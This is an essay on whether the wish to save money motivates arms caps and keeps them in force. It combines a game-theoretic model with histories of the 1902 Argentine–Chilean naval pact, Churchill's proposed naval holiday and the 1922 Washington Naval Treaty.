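# Saving money as a motive for arms caps, and whether such caps last

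## What a cap saves, and how to tell whether saving was the motive

An arms cap is an agreement between states that limits the number or total tonnage of a kind of weapon each may have. Argentina and Chile capped their navies in 1902. The United States, Britain and Japan capped their battleships in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers in 1972. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Governments have often defended these agreements partly as a way to save money, since a rival's promise to stop building makes it safer for them to stop too. It is harder to say whether a cap lasts once money is no longer short. That question now bears on proposals to cap the computing power that companies use to develop artificial intelligence, because those companies earn money from what they build.

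Caps are a form of arms control. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, counts any agreement by which states regulate part of their military capability as arms control, whether it covers the number, type, location or readiness of weapons. Hedley Bull, who helped found the modern theory of arms control, described it more broadly as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Krepon 2012, *Hedley Bull*). A quantitative cap restrains only numbers, so a state that has reached its limit can still pay to improve each weapon and spend freely on weapons that the agreement does not mention.

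A cap also differs from disarmament in that it need not reduce arsenals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the parties scrap ships, but the 1972 agreement held launchers at existing levels, and negotiators can also set a limit above what either side owns. Such a limit saves nothing at first, but it can spare both sides the cost of a future arms race.

### The three aims of arms control

Between about 1958 and 1962 a small group of strategists, most of them in the United States, gave up on general disarmament and looked for limited measures that enemies could agree on while remaining enemies. They settled on three aims. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin listed these as making war less likely, making it less violent if it came, and reducing what Larsen summarises as the political and economic costs of preparing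 for it. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article of the same year, Schelling wrote of "the costs and risks of preparation for war". Anyone asking about motives has to separate the costs from the risks, because building weapons takes money and may also be dangerous in itself.

Bull stated the economic aim more pointedly. In Larsen's paraphrase, arms control should release economic resources that states would otherwise squander on armaments. On this view, the gain is whatever else those resources could have produced, which need not be anything peaceful. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* observes that a government can spend the money on welfare or on security by other means, and the second choice may leave the defence budget unchanged.

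Most writers ranked saving money below safety. The strategist Herman Kahn, writing in 1967, thought it important but put it low on his list, and the French political thinker Raymond Aron put it last of the three aims in his lecture *Arms Control and Peace Research* (1979). Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, ranked it first. Michael Krepon's blog essay *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018) sets out the case that Brodie made in the journal *International Security* in 1976. Brodie held that an aim has to be worth achieving, consistent with the other aims and to some degree achievable. He thought the probability of war between the superpowers "extremely low" and doubted that treaties could change it much. He also thought that only very low numbers of warheads on all sides would make a nuclear war less destructive. Saving money met his tests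 best. His example was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept both superpowers from building large defences against missiles and so spared taxpayers an expensive system that did not work well.

This is an argument by elimination, so it depends heavily on Brodie's estimate of the risk of war. Krepon contests that estimate, above all for times of crisis, and argues that savings would be worthless if the result were nuclear war. He also thinks Brodie's example, the missile-defence treaty, is nearly the only one. Apart from that treaty, he calls the hope of saving money "fanciful", partly because governments bought new weapons to win votes for ratification.

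Brodie's position still has one advantage after Krepon's reply, since saving money requires no theory of what causes war. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that anyone who wants arms control to make war less likely needs such a theory, and that scholars have never agreed on one. In principle, a finance ministry can work out the savings by comparing the cost with a cap to the cost without one.

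### What a cap can save

A cap saves the difference between what a government spends under it and what it would have spent without it, but the second figure can't be observed. Several things can also keep a lower number of weapons from reducing spending. Yet when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow opened, Barber (1970), in *The Objectives of Arms Control*, remarked that many people took any arms control to be "inherently stabilizing and economical".

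A cap limits the number of weapons a state holds, but not what it spends on them each year. The economist Christopher Green, in *Economics of the Arms Race* (1983), compares an arsenal to the water in a washtub and military spending to the water running from the tap. A cap fixes the level in the tub, but the state still pays to crew, repair and replace its weapons. It can also improve them without adding to their number, which Green compares to making the water hotter. The capped weapons may account for only a small share of military spending. Green cites an estimate that even the superpowers put less than twenty per cent of theirs into nuclear arms.

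Weapons' heavy fixed costs are another obstacle to saving. Green notes that the average cost of a weapon falls as the production run lengthens, which is why governments like to sell arms abroad. A cap shortens the run. Suppose a missile costs 10 units of money to develop and 1 unit per copy to build. Twenty missiles cost 30 and ten cost 20, so a cap that halves the number saves a third of the money. If the parties sign after they have paid for development, the cap saves only the cost of the copies they don't build.

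A cap can also displace spending, freeing money that then goes into weapons it does not cover. Craft (2000), in *An analysis of the Washington naval agreements and the economic provisions*, describes two rival hypotheses from the Cold War. Under one, arms control permanently lowers military spending when certain conditions are met. Under the other, it raises spending by pushing money towards more advanced and more expensive weapons. Craft tested both on the navies of the 1920s and found that the United States, Britain and Japan all saved money after signing, but that the savings soon eroded as the three developed new weapons. The evidence covers only one treaty and one decade, but it is the best-known case of a cap that governments promoted to voters as a way to save money.

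### Why a wish to save can hold a cap together

Even when a cap saves everyone money, each party needs a reason not to break it. Green illustrates the problem with two nations, A and B, that start with similar arsenals. Each has a security index of 1.0 if neither adds weapons. If both add, both fall to 0.8, because there are more weapons and neither has gained on the other. If only one adds, its index rises to 1.2 and its rival's falls to 0.7. A is therefore better off adding weapons whether B holds back (1.2 rather than 1.0) or adds (0.8 rather than 0.7). The same is true for B, so both add and end at 0.8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back.

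Green's nations choose only once, but real governments choose every year, and one that cheats this year has to live with the consequences next year. A simple repeated game captures this and includes money explicitly. Each year two states decide whether to build. A state gains an advantage worth b only if it builds alone. Any state that builds bears a net cost k, which is what building costs it minus anything it earns from what it has built, and a danger d, the added risk that comes with arming. A state that holds back while its rival builds loses s, which is larger than k + d, so a state facing a builder would rather build too. All these quantities are measured on the same scale.

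| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | b − k − d | −k − d |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −s |

The last parameter, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values future gains. A gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now, so a patient government has a δ close to 1.

Now suppose that both states keep the cap for as long as the other does, and that after any breach both build for ever. Keeping the cap yields 0 every year. Breaking it yields b − k − d in the first year and −(k + d) in every later year. In other words, the cheat collects b once and pays k + d every year from then on. Because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), that endless series of payments is worth (k + d)/(1 − δ) today, and the whole breach is worth b − (k + d)/(1 − δ). The cap holds when this is zero or less, which is to say when

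k + d ≥ (1 − δ)b.

The left side is the yearly burden of an open race. The right side is the one-time prize for cheating, expressed as an equal yearly income. Take b = 10, δ = 0.8 and d = 0, so that the right side is 2. With a net cost of 3, cheating is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and neither state wants to cheat. With a net cost of 1, cheating is worth 10 − 5 = +5, and the cap collapses. The states' patience and the size of the prize are the same in both cases. Only the net cost has fallen, either because building has become cheaper or because it now recovers some of its cost.

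Danger counts the same way as cost in this formula, so if the net cost falls to 1 but both governments put the danger of a race at 1 or more, the cap survives. A cap that rests on the budget motive alone (a party's wish to avoid the cost of building) should therefore end when that wish fades, and a cap that outlasts the wish must have another basis. A cap is unnecessary when k + d exceeds b, here 10, because building is then not worthwhile even for a state that builds alone, and both will hold back without a treaty. The wish to save money makes a cap useful only between those two limits, where a race is expensive enough for the threat of one to matter but not expensive enough to stop a state from starting one.

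An older model treats cost as a brake that needs no agreement. The British mathematician Lewis Richardson supposed that a country adds weapons faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it has itself, because of what he called the "fatigue and expense of keeping up defenses". If x and y are the two arsenals, then

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g and dy/dt = c·x − n·y + h,

where a and c measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, m and n measure fatigue, and g and h stand for grievance. The race settles at a fixed level when m·n is greater than a·c, that is, when expense outweighs alarm. Green is sceptical that it does. He cites a test by Gillespie and colleagues in which the American–Soviet race, taken by itself, had no stable resting point, though one appeared once the researchers counted in the allies. He concludes that the economic burden could do little more than slow the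 growth of military spending. But he says openly that he left the Soviet economy out because he did not know enough about it, and that was the economy under the greater strain.

The repeated game assumes that each state sees a breach at once. If a rival takes n years to notice, the cheat collects b for n years and the condition becomes k + d ≥ (1 − δⁿ)b. With a delay of two years, the right side rises from 2 to 3.6, and the cap that held at a net cost of 3 fails. Inspection and cost can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, so the parties have to catch a cheat faster as building becomes cheaper.

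The game also represents each state as a single decision-maker. In practice taxpayers bear k while officers, engineers and contractors earn a living from it, and Green describes how they tend to advise, sometimes with good reason, against letting down the country's guard. A government that expects to lose office next year may care little about the years after that, which lowers δ. If both sides know that building will become cheap in a certain year and that both will then build, the threat of a race deters neither side in the year before, since the race is coming anyway. The same reasoning applies to the year before that, so a cap can collapse well before the budget improves.

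Finally, real parties are unequal. The condition has to hold for each of them, so the cap is only as strong as the commitment of the party with the most to gain from leaving. Poverty can also weaken a state's threat to answer a breach, and a state too poor to answer one invites it. Green argues that if the index for mutual arming drops from 0.8 to 0.6, below the 0.7 of the nation left behind, the rational course is to halt. That is right for a nation that expects its rival to build, but one that expects its rival to hold back still does better by building (1.2) than by holding back too (1.0). Each therefore hopes to build while the other gives way. The effect of poverty fits one of the lessons that Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, draws from the naval conference of 1922, that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters greatly alongside the forces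 it already has.

### The comparison with a cartel

Economists know this structure from cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output or keep prices up. All members earn more when everyone holds back, but each could earn even more by secretly selling extra while the others comply. Green gives the milder example of beer and cigarette advertising. An extra dollar of advertising may bring the industry less than a dollar, but each firm spends it because it fears losing customers to the others. A cap on advertising would raise all their profits.

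Two findings about cartels also apply to arms. The first is that rivals who may not compete in one way find another. Green's classic example is American airlines before 1978, which competed by means other than price when the government regulated their fares. He thinks the 1972 launcher limits may likewise have shifted effort into accuracy and cruise missiles. The second, Green argues, is that even a cartel agreement covering every conceivable form of competition will probably break down eventually unless a court will enforce it, and is likely to fail sooner the more members it has. He infers that a lasting arms agreement needs something like an international police force.

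The repeated game gives a reason to doubt that last step, because in it the fear of a renewed race enforces the agreement. Green notes that some economists would expect rivals to negotiate a self-enforcing pact, but he answers that poor information, bargaining costs and quarrels over who gets what usually prevent it. Both positions are compatible with the formula, since a cartel or a cap can last for years on self-interest and then break when one of the formula's quantities changes. The comparison between the two is limited, because outsiders lose when firms collude but may gain when armed states do. States under a cap also have no customers, so they gain from restraint by spending less, whereas a cartel's members gain by charging higher prices.

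### Four things to ask of a cap

A government's signature on an arms cap does not show why it signed. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three purposes that governments have pursued through arms control: disarmament, stability and military advantage. Saving money enters his list only as a benefit that advocates of disarmament hope for when resources leave the arms industry. He finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes, and that an agreement's purpose may change over its lifetime. The first evidence to look for is therefore what ministers said to each other. Speeches are weak evidence, because thrift is a respectable public reason for almost any treaty. Cabinet minutes and budget papers are better, especially where a finance minister and an admiral disagree. They are most useful when they indicate whether the government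 would have signed even if money had not been short. Such records hardly exist for some parties, and Maurer says that Soviet documents are too scarce for historians to judge easily whether a negotiation succeeded.

One question is whether the cuts were already under way before negotiations began. Costlow thinks arms control typically reflects a state's willingness to adjust its forces and seldom creates it. If a legislature had stopped paying for ships before the diplomats met, the treaty did not cause the savings up to that point, although it may have kept building from starting again. In the game, such a state may have been near the upper bound, where building was not worthwhile even for a state that built alone.

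The next step is to compare total military spending with spending on the capped weapons. If spending on the capped weapons falls but the total does not, the money has moved elsewhere in the budget. If both fall, the cap may still not be the cause. American military spending dropped by about 14 per cent in real terms between 1970 and 1979, a decade that began with the first nuclear caps, but Green attributes much, if not all, of the drop to the end of the Vietnam War.

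The timing of a cap's end can help show whether saving money was the motive. Bull warned that no system of arms control would persist "unless certain political conditions are fulfilled", and a shortage of money may be one of those conditions. If a cap ends soon after its members grow richer, or after building becomes cheaper, the budget motive was probably sustaining it. If a party leaves while still short of money, something else changed, perhaps the value it put on getting ahead. Dates alone can mislead, because political calm and tight budgets often arrive together, typically after a war. Critics of arms control, as *Arms Control and Arms Race* reports, say that states reach agreements most easily when they need them least. A cap signed in a calm period may end because the calm did, even if budgets recover at the same time. The most informative cases are those in which a government left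 although it could hardly afford to build, or stayed although it could easily afford to build.

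## Before 1914: a cap between Argentina and Chile, none between Britain and Germany

In May 1902 Argentina and Chile agreed to stop buying warships, and they kept the agreement for nearly all of its five-year term. Ten years later Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, invited Germany to join Britain in a year without new battleships. He repeated the invitation twice in 1913, but Germany never accepted. Ministers in all four countries were struggling to pay for their fleets, so a shortage of money alone can't explain why only one pair agreed.

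### Warships bought on credit

Argentina and Chile had disputed the ownership of Patagonia, the southern end of the continent, since the 1840s, and they nearly went to war over it in 1878. From 1887 each bought warships to outdo the other's last purchase. Chile began with £3.1 million for a battleship, two cruisers and two torpedo vessels. Argentina bought ships worth £4.5 million between 1890 and 1898, largely with foreign loans, and by 1896 its government owed 421 million gold pesos abroad. Neither country could build a large warship itself, so both ordered from European yards.

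In 1898 Argentina and Chile agreed to let Britain settle the disputed part of their border. But the arbitration was slow, and in 1901 both countries resumed buying warships. Argentina ordered two armoured cruisers from Italy. Chile ordered two fast battleships from Britain, paying partly out of its gold reserve, and Argentina began arranging to buy two larger ones of 15,000 tons. *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* (Garay, 2012) reports that President Julio Roca of Argentina had warned the Chilean envoy that he would buy two ships for every one Chile added.

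Neither government could keep this up. As early as 1898, Chile's finance minister could not borrow on the European market, so he borrowed £400,000 from the Banco de Tarapacá and presented the deal as a domestic one to protect the country's credit abroad. Chile also borrowed £2 million to buy guns from the German firm Krupp, and bankers eventually refused to lend it more until it settled with Argentina.

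Argentina was little better off. Its foreign debt had been a heavy burden since the financial crisis of 1890. *La trama política detrás de la crisis de 1901* (Vence Conti, 2016) describes how full payments fell due again in 1901, when armaments were taking a growing share of revenue. In 1900 a syndicate led by the London bank Baring Brothers had drawn up a plan to exchange the old debts for 430 million gold pesos of new bonds, secured on customs revenue. The government hoped a single, sounder bond would reopen the market to new loans. When the bill reached Congress in 1901, students and newspapers campaigned against it. Roca declared a state of siege and then withdrew the bill.

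By March 1902, according to Garay, both treasuries were close to collapse and the bankers feared a default. Baring, which was strong in Buenos Aires, and Rothschild, which was strong in Santiago, pressed the British government to stop the purchases. The government had its own reason to act, since a war would have disrupted Britain's large trade with both countries.

### The pact of May 1902

British envoys in the two capitals brokered the talks, and Argentina and Chile signed the agreements in Santiago on 28 May. One treaty made the British government the standing arbiter of their future disputes for ten years, and a separate convention dealt with their navies. Both texts appear in *La paz chileno-arjentina*, a Chilean pamphlet of the time that also reprints the arguments over them.

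Under the convention each government gave up the ships it had under construction and promised to buy no others for the time being. For five years neither would enlarge its navy without giving the other eighteen months' notice. Both also promised to reduce their existing fleets, within a year, to a *discreta equivalencia*, a reasonable balance. The limit did not apply to coastal forts or to vessels meant only for defending ports, and the negotiators gave submarines as an example. Both sides could therefore still spend on these cheaper naval defences.

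The notice rule took away most of the reward for cheating. A large warship took two years or more to build, and an order in a British or Italian yard was hard to hide. A government that wanted to get ahead openly would have had to warn its rival and then wait while the rival ordered ships too. In the repeated game set out earlier, this means the prize b was small and the delay before discovery was short, so even a modest cost of racing could sustain the cap.

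Argentina and Chile recovered some of the money they had already spent on the ships by selling them to other navies. The two governments extended the delivery dates by two months to allow time for a sale, and ruled out any buyer that had a dispute with either of them. Britain bought Chile's two battleships, and Japan bought Argentina's two cruisers shortly before its war with Russia. Argentina also dropped its plan for the two larger battleships, so the two navies did without six big ships in total.

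Reducing the existing fleets caused more trouble. In July 1902 the governments agreed that neither had to sell any existing ship and that disarming some would be enough. In August five Chilean deputies published a manifesto against the pact. Argentina's fleet was the stronger, and the deputies put the ratio of offensive power at 2.26 to 1 in its favour. They said that the two battleships Chile was giving up would have restored the balance, and that a well-run navy could make a disarmed ship ready for war in 24 hours. The Chilean lower house still approved the convention by 53 votes to 13. A further accord of 9 January 1903, printed as *Agreement concluded and signed between the Argentine Republic and Chile*, put the terms into effect. Chile disarmed one battleship and Argentina two cruisers, but all three kept their main guns because Argentina had no crane strong enough to lift out the cruisers'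 turrets.

Money probably explains the date of the pact better than its terms. Roca attributed the end of the race to the two countries' weakened credit, as did the American envoy in Buenos Aires. Chile's acceptance of lasting inferiority at sea also suggests a financial motive. The dissenting deputies complained that London controlled the nation's credit, and called the arrangement a badly disguised protectorate. But the convention's stated purpose was to remove causes of "disquiet or suspicion". Julio Zegers, who defended the pact in the Chilean press, wrote first of twenty years of living with the possibility of war, and then of its effect on public finances and private fortunes. Chile also gained something in exchange for its weaker fleet. According to Garay, Argentina accepted the Pacific as Chile's sphere of influence, which left Chile freer in its disputes with Peru and Bolivia. King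 Edward VII gave his award on the border in November 1902, which removed the main reason for the fleets.

### Brazil and the end of the pact

Neither party broke the cap. The threat to it came from Brazil, which had not signed it. Profits from coffee and rubber gave Brazilian politicians the means to rebuild a neglected navy. They wanted other states to recognise Brazil as a power, and they wanted to counter the fleets that Argentina and Chile had built up in the 1890s, which the pact had stopped from growing but left largely intact.

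Brazil's Congress approved a naval programme in December 1904 and a year later authorised £4.2 million for new ships, at first including three small battleships. Then in 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose main guns were all heavy and which made earlier battleships obsolete. Brazil scrapped the hulls it had begun and ordered three of the new type, also called dreadnoughts. British yards started on two of them in April 1907. A few months earlier, Argentina's foreign minister had said that any one of the smaller battleships first planned could destroy the Argentine and Chilean fleets together. Argentina and Chile soon agreed to end their pact some months early.

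Argentina did not reply at once. In June 1908 a new foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, proposed asking Brazil to hand over one of its two unfinished dreadnoughts and threatening invasion if it refused. The plan leaked, the public objected to borrowing heavily for a war, and Zeballos resigned. The lower house voted for three dreadnoughts in August, but the Senate rejected the bill. It passed in December, after Brazil declined an offer to buy one of its ships. Socialists protested that the country had better uses for £14 million, which was about three times the value of all the ships Argentina had bought between 1890 and 1898. An American company won the contract for two ships, at about £2.2 million each, and construction began in 1910.

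Chile was slower still because an earthquake at Valparaíso in 1906 and a steep fall in the nitrate market in 1907 had upset its finances. It approved the money in 1910 and in July 1911 chose a British design for two even larger ships.

Argentina's exports grew strongly during the decade and its credit recovered, and without that it could not have afforded the bill of 1908. But the end of the shortage was not enough to restart the old race with Chile. Neither country ordered a battleship for more than two years after the pact lapsed. Argentina then ordered in reply to Brazil, and Chile in reply to Argentina, although Chile had only recently come through a slump.

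Brazil therefore seems to have mattered more to Argentina and Chile than their own recovery did. Money still mattered, because a commodity boom had made Brazil a rival in the first place. If the Brazilian order had come in 1902, Argentina could hardly have matched it, and the pact might have survived because there was no alternative. Garay goes further and treats 1891 to 1923 as one regional contest for prestige, in which Argentina competed first with Chile and then with Brazil. On that reading, a cap between two of the three contestants was never likely to last long.

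Expense also helped limit the navies after the pact ended. At the end of 1910 Argentina, whose president had been urging Brazil to end the race, decided not to take up its option on a third dreadnought. In 1913, with its economy slowing and larger ships already outclassing its own third dreadnought, Brazil sold that ship to the Ottoman Empire. The First World War then stopped European shipyards from supplying South America.

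### Churchill's naval holiday

The race between Britain and Germany was much larger. From 1908 to 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17. The German naval budget nearly doubled and the British one rose by over 40 per cent. These figures come from Maurer (2014), an article in the Churchill magazine *Finest Hour* by John H. Maurer of the US Naval War College (not the John Maurer who wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*). In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and the British wanted fewer German ships. Haldane came home without an agreement.

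Churchill tried a simpler approach in Parliament on 18 March. For every capital ship that Germany added to its programme, he said, Britain would build two. But if Germany left out the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would leave out the corresponding five. He called this a holiday. It needed no treaty or bargaining, since each side could see whether the other had begun any ships. In March 1913 he offered to drop four British ships for two German ones in the following year. In Manchester that October he put figures on the same exchange: over three years Britain would save £12 million and Germany £6 million, or about £3 million a ship. (The word came back in 1922, when Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on a ten-year naval holiday.)

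Churchill's offer of restraint would have saved money, but that was not his only reason for making it. Annual naval spending had risen by more than £18 million under the Liberal government, many Liberals hated it, and the chancellor, David Lloyd George, called the arms race "organised insanity". The offer helped Churchill hold his party together while he kept building warships. In May 1914, hoping to meet the German navy secretary at Kiel, he told the prime minister and foreign secretary that he expected no agreement. He wanted to clear up misunderstandings in case conditions improved, and he pointed to the strong feeling at home about naval spending. Maurer nevertheless thinks he was sincere, and the German ambassador in London reported that he meant the idea "completely seriously".

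### Why Germany declined

Kaiser Wilhelm II replied privately to the first offer, saying that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. His navy secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, told a Reichstag committee in February 1914 that he knew of the proposal only from the newspapers, and that Germany would reject a formal proposal too.

Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, traces the failure to agree on a cap to conflicting aims. Britain wanted to remove the German naval threat, while Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. A holiday on Churchill's terms would have preserved Britain's lead. The German government first wanted a political understanding that would improve its position in Europe, and expected the naval question to matter less afterwards. Tirpitz and the Kaiser also saw the offer as a ploy to turn Germans against the fleet.

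A pause also threatened to disrupt the shipbuilding industry and cause unemployment and social unrest. This objection weakens Churchill's arithmetic. A government that orders a battleship from its own yards also keeps skilled workers employed and maintains its shipbuilding industry, so the net cost to Germany was lower than the £3 million price. A one-year pause saves especially little, because the yards have to keep their workers or replace them for the following year.

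Many Germans did want to save the money. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending, and his successor was just as opposed. The Social Democrats, who voted against naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag that January. Tirpitz himself worried in 1913 that the burden of new defence bills on taxpayers would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". But the people who felt the shortage did not make the decision. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* describes Tirpitz as holding a veto over any deal, and the Kaiser regularly took his side.

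### Restraint without a treaty

The naval race slowed even without a cap. Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that after 1912 leaders in both countries concluded that they gained from holding back as long as the other side did. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma and credits much of the slowdown to Churchill's tit-for-tat rule of matching German building. Churchill also threatened to outbuild any German increase, so Tirpitz could see in advance that a new programme would gain him nothing.

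Part of the slowdown was already scheduled, because the German naval law of 1908 had provided for four new capital ships a year up to 1911 and fewer after that. Germany's restraint after 1912 lay in not adding to the programme again. Britain was also far ahead. By the outbreak of war it had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany therefore had less to gain from building faster, with or without an understanding.

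Within Germany the army now had a stronger claim on funds than the navy. The defence bills that alarmed Tirpitz in 1913 were mainly for a great enlargement of the army, which the government paid for with a special levy on wealth. This made money for ships harder to find. When Tirpitz asked for an extra 150 to 200 million marks in the spring of 1914, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, put him off on both diplomatic and financial grounds. The savings on ships did little for taxpayers or for peace, because army spending had grown and Tirpitz and the Kaiser were only waiting for a better moment to ask again.

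### Two kinds of shortage

Argentina and Chile could no longer find lenders, while Britain and Germany faced opposition to higher taxes, a much weaker constraint because a government can overrule it. No bank could put the kind of pressure on Berlin that London banks put on Santiago. The lenders' pressure also reached Argentina and Chile through a broker that both had already accepted as judge of their border, and no outside power had that standing with Britain and Germany.

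The two rivalries were also about different things. Once an arbitrator had drawn the border in Patagonia, a larger fleet was worth less to both Argentina and Chile. Tirpitz and the Kaiser wanted ships to make Germany a world power, which no arbitrator could grant. In the game's terms, they put the prize b so high, and the danger d so low, that saving £2 million a year could not change their minds.

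Stopping also had different domestic consequences for the two pairs. Argentina bought its cruisers from a shipyard in Genoa, so giving one up took work from Italians. Germany built its own battleships, and a minister who gave one up risked putting German shipbuilders out of work.

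## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: why three governments stopped building

The United States, Britain and Japan all built their own battleships, so a halt would take work from their own shipyards. They still agreed to one on 6 February 1922, when they signed a treaty with France and Italy after three months of talks in Washington. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and stopped nearly all new building of them for ten years. Together, the three largest navies gave up 70 capital ships that they had built, begun or planned.

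### Three governments in 1921

The race began in 1916, when Congress authorised sixteen capital ships of a new and more powerful generation. President Woodrow Wilson said he wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and after the war he used the programme as a threat. According to the American Foreign Relations encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he told the Senate that it could have the League of Nations and disarmament, or more ships and higher taxes. The Senate rejected the League, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships either. In December 1920 it failed to approve more money for the programme.

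The United States was in a slump by then. The naval-history site Navy General Board puts the drop in output at 17 per cent in 14 months, though much of that was probably due to falling prices. *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure* (O'Neil, 2003) puts national product at constant prices only about 3.5 per cent lower in 1921 than in 1920.

Senator William Borah of Idaho turned this reluctance into a motion that the United States, Britain and Japan cut their building programmes by half. He had fought the League, and he wanted to disprove Wilson's claim that a country outside it would have to arm. Congress later voted overwhelmingly for a resolution asking the president to call a conference of the three countries for that purpose.

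The new president, Warren Harding, had campaigned on fiscal cuts but still wanted the ships. In *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, John H. Maurer explains that Harding meant to make Britain and Japan a generous offer, so that if they turned it down, he could go back to Congress for the money. A month before the conference opened, Harding told a friendly journalist, off the record, that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

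Britain still had the largest navy, but the interest on its war debts came to about £1 million a day. On 15 August 1919 the cabinet told the three armed services to budget on the assumption that Britain would fight no major war for ten years, while leaving room to expand their trained units in an emergency. This instruction, the Ten Year Rule, gave the Treasury a reason to refuse any admiral who asked for money against a future enemy, but it set no limit on ships. The navy went on planning to equal the strongest foreign fleet, a policy known as the One-Power Standard. Costlow writes that the government renewed the assumption every year, but according to Hansard (1923), the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister confirmed in March 1923 that the ten years ran from 1919. The rule lasted until 1932, according to *1921-1922 Washington Naval Conference*, a page on the GlobalSecurity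 website.

British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921. In May the Treasury told departments to cut ordinary spending from £603 million to £490 million, and the government appointed a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes, a former minister, to find savings that the departments would not. In a secret interim report that December, the Committee on National Expenditure (1921) complained that the armed services were planning more fighting power than Britain had ever had, "with a broken and exhausted Europe and with no German menace". Since 1914 the number of men the navy needed to crew its fighting ships in wartime had fallen from 109,500 to 71,170, but its shore establishments had grown from 6,700 men to 16,060. The committee counted 30 British capital ships against 20 American and 10 Japanese ships of the dreadnought type. It suggested moving some of the British ships into reserve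 and selling others, and its proposals did not include any savings from the talks in Washington.

The prime minister, David Lloyd George, hated the idea of coming second at sea. But in December 1920 he warned his colleagues that a naval race would set Britain against "the greatest resources in the world", and that the Americans might retaliate by demanding harsh terms for repaying the war debt. The cabinet still authorised four new capital ships in July 1921.

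Japan was under the greatest financial strain. Its navy wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. The budget for 1920–21 provided 863 million yen of special naval spending up to 1927, according to the Directory and Chronicle (1921), an annual guide to East Asia. Total naval spending rose from 83 million yen in 1914 to 484 million in 1921, far more than wartime inflation can explain. The navy then took about a third of the national budget, and the army and navy together took about half. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the ships, admitted that national wealth had not kept pace and said, "I am at my wit's end." In January 1921 the prime minister, Hara Takashi, announced that Japan would "gladly" join an agreement to limit arms.

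The National Interest adds that Japan's economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. O'Neil's series dates a fall of that size to 1922, after 6 per cent growth in 1921, so the slump may have come too late to influence the negotiators. Japan's shortage of foreign currency came early enough to do so. The country was running a deficit on its international payments and hoped for loans from Wall Street. The London banks that pressed Argentina and Chile in 1902 were outside their naval race, but in 1921 the United States was Britain's creditor, the lender Japan hoped to borrow from, and the rival both would have to race.

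### Hughes's offer and the final terms

Harding left the plan to his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, who kept it secret until the conference opened on 12 November 1921. Delegates expected a welcoming speech, but Hughes proposed an immediate ten-year halt to building capital ships and named the ships that each navy should scrap. He based the limits on a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, close to their existing strengths, and wanted to apply the same ratio to smaller warships.

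The three governments accepted most of what US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed for capital ships. The limits he proposed for smaller ships failed, because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade and France insisted on submarines. Apart from capital ships and aircraft carriers, each navy could build as many warships as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches.

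| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships given up, built or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 30 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 23 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 17 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |

The ten-year holiday had exceptions from the start. Japan refused to give up its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, for which schoolchildren had donated money. In return for Japan keeping it, the United States could finish two more ships of its latest class, and Britain could build two new ones. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty was to run until the end of 1936.

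The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. Japanese naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and the Americans would not go above 60. When Katō cabled Tokyo for instructions, the naval authorities replied that a breakdown in the talks would start a much more intense arms race and that Japan clearly could not "compete with the United States numerically". Katō then accepted 60 per cent, on condition that Britain and the United States build no new fortifications on their islands in the western Pacific. Hughes thought this a minor concession because he believed Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

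### Takahashi's surplus

An ultranationalist assassinated Hara in 1921, before the treaty was signed, and his finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, succeeded him as premier. Takahashi thought that Japan should work with Britain and the United States and leave China alone, and that money spent on warships would do more good in schools, railways and other public works. He said the economic situation obliged the government to be frugal wherever it could. He told the Diet, the Japanese parliament, that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future".

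Besides saving money, Takahashi wanted civilians to control the armed forces. According to the University of Pittsburgh's website about Japan, Hara had suppressed Takahashi's memorandum on the army's general staff because it was too inflammatory to publish. A treaty that took money away from the admirals suited that aim, even in a year of plenty.

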